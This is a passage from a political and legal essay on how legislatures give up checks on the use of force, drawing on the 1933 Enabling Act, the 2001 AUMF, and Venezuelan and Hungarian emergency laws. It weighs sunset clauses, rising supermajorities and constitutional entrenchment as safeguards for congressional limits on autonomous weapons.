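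Miscalculation fits what some members said later. Oskar Farny of the Centre claimed after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known what Hitler would do. Yet Kaas had publicly warned in early March that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power, and a confidential party memo discussed the fate of Italy's Catholic party under fascism. Ermakoff concludes that the members knew what Hitler would do. Schneider gives more weight to Hitler's false promises, and the Centre probably would not have asked for a letter and a committee if it had expected nothing from them. The members probably understood Hitler's aims but overestimated how much his promises would delay them.

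A third explanation, that the Centre secretly sympathized with the Nazis, fits poorly with the party's anguish on the day of the vote. Brüning called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament," and another former chancellor, Joseph Wirth, opposed it in the party's private meeting, though both then voted yes.

Ermakoff's explanation is that most members wanted to do whatever their colleagues did, but didn't know what that would be. Kaas told the meeting that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone, so "the vote needs to be depersonalized". Understanding Society's *Non-action in times of catastrophe* (2019) compares this to an assurance game, in which many people would resist if they were confident that enough others would.

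Suppose ten members dislike a bill. The first will refuse to vote for it whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other member does, the third if two others do, and so on. All ten refuse. If police arrest the first member, or party leaders persuade him to support the bill, nobody refuses, although the other nine have not changed their minds.

This account explains the Centre's behavior better than the others do, but coercion still mattered. The arrests removed members who would have refused regardless, and the armed men gave the rest a reason to hide in a group. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because a group waiting for a signal can go either way.

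It does suggest that a vote to give up a check on force should be held by roll call, after a delay long enough for opponents to find each other and commit themselves in public. The German government introduced its bill on 21 March, and it was in force three days later.

### The 2001 authorization and its new enemies

Legislatures more often lose a check gradually, by passing a limited law that the executive keeps stretching. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized force against those the president determined had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks or harbored the people responsible. The Senate approved it by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Congress had rejected a White House draft that would also have authorized force to prevent any future terrorism.

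Government lawyers soon extended the authorization to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it. Congress used similar words in a 2011 law about detaining prisoners, which made the reading easier to defend. By 2016 presidents had cited the authorization for operations in 14 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service. The targets included the Islamic State, which had split from al-Qaeda and was fighting it, and al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist as a separate organization in 2001.

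The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force has no end date and names no enemy or country. Some flexibility was reasonable, since terrorist groups merge and change their names. The authorization also allows operations under it to continue past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. In December 2025 Congress repealed its old authorizations for war against Iraq but left this one in place, though most current members have never voted on it.

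### Enabling laws in Venezuela and Hungary

Venezuela's constitution lets three-fifths of the National Assembly authorize the president to make laws by decree. Hugo Chávez obtained such powers several times. In December 2010 the outgoing assembly gave him 18 months of them, citing floods, just before a new assembly took office in which his party would be one seat short of three-fifths. In 2013 his successor, Nicolás Maduro, needed 99 of the 165 votes and had 98. As in Berlin, the government got its majority partly by changing which members voted. The assembly lifted an opposition member's immunity over corruption charges, and her replacement supplied the last vote.

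Under Hungary's constitution, emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March 2020, parliament passed a law, by 137 votes to 53, that approved extensions in advance for as long as the pandemic emergency lasted. Parliament could still withdraw its consent, but the decrees would no longer lapse if it did nothing. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats.

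Hungary's government ended that emergency in June 2020, and its defenders cite this as proof that the alarm was exaggerated. The government declared another emergency that November. In 2022 it declared one over the war in Ukraine, which parliament extended repeatedly.

### Three ways to lose a check on autonomous force

A legislature is most likely to give up its check through a broad standing authorization, because members could vote for one without thinking they were giving anything up. Suppose Congress lets the president use 300 armed drones against a militia that attacks tankers in a strait. If the resolution also covers the militia's "associates", government lawyers could use that word to justify sending the drones to another sea years later without a new vote. If it authorizes "autonomous systems" without naming one, the president could use a kind of drone that nobody had designed when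 Congress voted.

A waiver can also become routine. In 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A 1976 law required Congress to consider each emergency every six months, but neither house voted to end one until 2019. Senator Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on a weapon for a year at a time, and these waivers would probably stop getting attention after several renewals.

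Finally, Congress could repeal the check in a crisis or bury the repeal in a large bill. In 2006 it used the annual defense act to widen the president's power to send troops into American states, although all 50 governors objected. Congress undid the change a little more than a year later, so a quiet repeal need not be permanent.

Restoring a check is usually harder than repealing it. A president who wants more freedom will sign a repeal, so the repeal needs only ordinary majorities and enough senators to overcome a filibuster. If the same president opposes bringing the check back, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

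### Expiry dates and narrow permissions

One defense is a sunset clause, like the three-year limit on approvals under S.4656. Such clauses have a mixed record. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020 amid a dispute over renewal. An expiry date forces a debate, but members who fear blame for the next attack tend to vote to extend the powers.

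It also matters whether the permission or the restriction expires. Under S.4656, the permission would expire and the ban would return. The bipartisan House bill on AI targeting would require targets to be checked by other means for five years, after which the safeguard would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

Naming the weapon, the enemy and the place would have prevented much of what happened to the 2001 authorization. But narrow permissions go out of date. An enemy can move its boats out of the permitted area, and a software update can turn an approved drone into a different weapon. Congress would have to vote often, and tired members would be tempted to write the next permission more broadly.

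### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of sunset in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend them for two months by a simple majority. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 percent for later ones.

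Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" assumes that fear fades, and that if an emergency is still real after six months, most of the opposition should be persuaded of it too. Starting with the highest threshold would have achieved little in the cases above.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | 444 | 94 | 83% |
| France, 1940 | 569 | 80 | 88% |
| US House, 2001 | 420 | 1 | Over 99% |
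| Hungary, 2020 | 137 | 53 | 72% |

Only Hungary's law would have failed at 80 percent. The later votes might still help if opponents are free to cast them. The 2001 authorization would have needed 70 percent by about January 2002 and 80 percent from that spring. It would probably have passed those votes too, but voting every two months would eventually have forced Congress to discuss Yemen and Somalia. In Germany, a second vote would have fallen in late May 1933. By then, as Schneider notes, the Social Democrats had stopped opposing Hitler in parliament. He had banned every other party before a third vote would have come due in late July.

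A party with 53 senators would need 7, 17 and then 27 votes from the other side at successive steps. At the last step, 21 senators could end a mission that the other 79 supported. That seems too strict for a patrol protecting tankers. Ackerman designed the scheme for emergency powers at home, and it fits armed machines on American streets much better.

### Why Congress cannot bind its successors

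Congress could pass Ackerman's scheme as an ordinary statute, but a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to whichever Congress is sitting. In 1810 Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." If a statute required a two-thirds vote of each house for its repeal, and a later Congress repealed it with 51 percent, the courts would almost certainly apply the later law. Each house can also change its own rules, including any that guarantee a vote.

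The same principle weakens the War Powers Resolution. Justice Department lawyers treated funding for the Kosovo war as approval despite section 8, arguing that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate how a later Congress gives its consent.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures should be allowed to entrench statutes against repeal, since they already bind their successors in practice by borrowing money and signing contracts. Few courts seem likely to agree. The power would also be risky, because a Congress friendly to the president could entrench a permission to use robots as easily as a ban.

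### Putting the check in the constitution

An amendment to the US Constitution would bind later Congresses. It needs two-thirds of both houses and the legislatures or conventions of 38 states, so 13 states can block it. That difficulty would protect the check, but it also makes the amendment very unlikely to pass. The amendment's definition of an autonomous weapon would also be hard to correct as the technology changed.

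A high voting threshold alone does not protect these checks, since the Enabling Act passed as a constitutional amendment. Sweden requires parliament to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. That rule would have stopped a four-day operation like Hitler's, provided the election was free.

Before 1933, the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, argued that the power to amend a constitution did not include the power to destroy it. Leading scholars rejected this, as Schneider recounts, and one dismissed it as wishful thinking about the law. Germany's 1949 Basic Law adopted a similar idea in Article 79, often called the eternity clause, which bars any majority from abolishing democracy, the separation of powers or the federal system. Article 80 requires any law that lets the government issue regulations to specify their content, purpose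 and scope, which rules out a general grant of power like the one of 1933.

Those rules depend on judges who will apply them and officials who will obey the judges. In 1933, German legal scholars helped explain away the limits in the Enabling Act, partly because they were caught up in events. A modern government could instead fill the Constitutional Court with sympathetic judges before testing the clause, though this would be difficult because electing judges requires a two-thirds majority.

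Since 1968, the Basic Law has also allowed a Joint Committee to take over parliament's work if parliament cannot meet during a state of defense. The committee has 48 members, two-thirds from the Bundestag and one-third from the states' chamber. The Bundestag's seats are divided by party strength, and no member may belong to the government. The committee cannot amend the constitution, and its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defense ends. Germany has never had to use it.

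Such a committee might have helped South Korea's Assembly in 2024, since 48 people can gather somewhere safe more easily than 300. But the committee can decide by a two-thirds vote that parliament is unable to meet. That vote can pass with as few as 25 members in favor, so a president with obedient machines would have fewer people to arrest or persuade.
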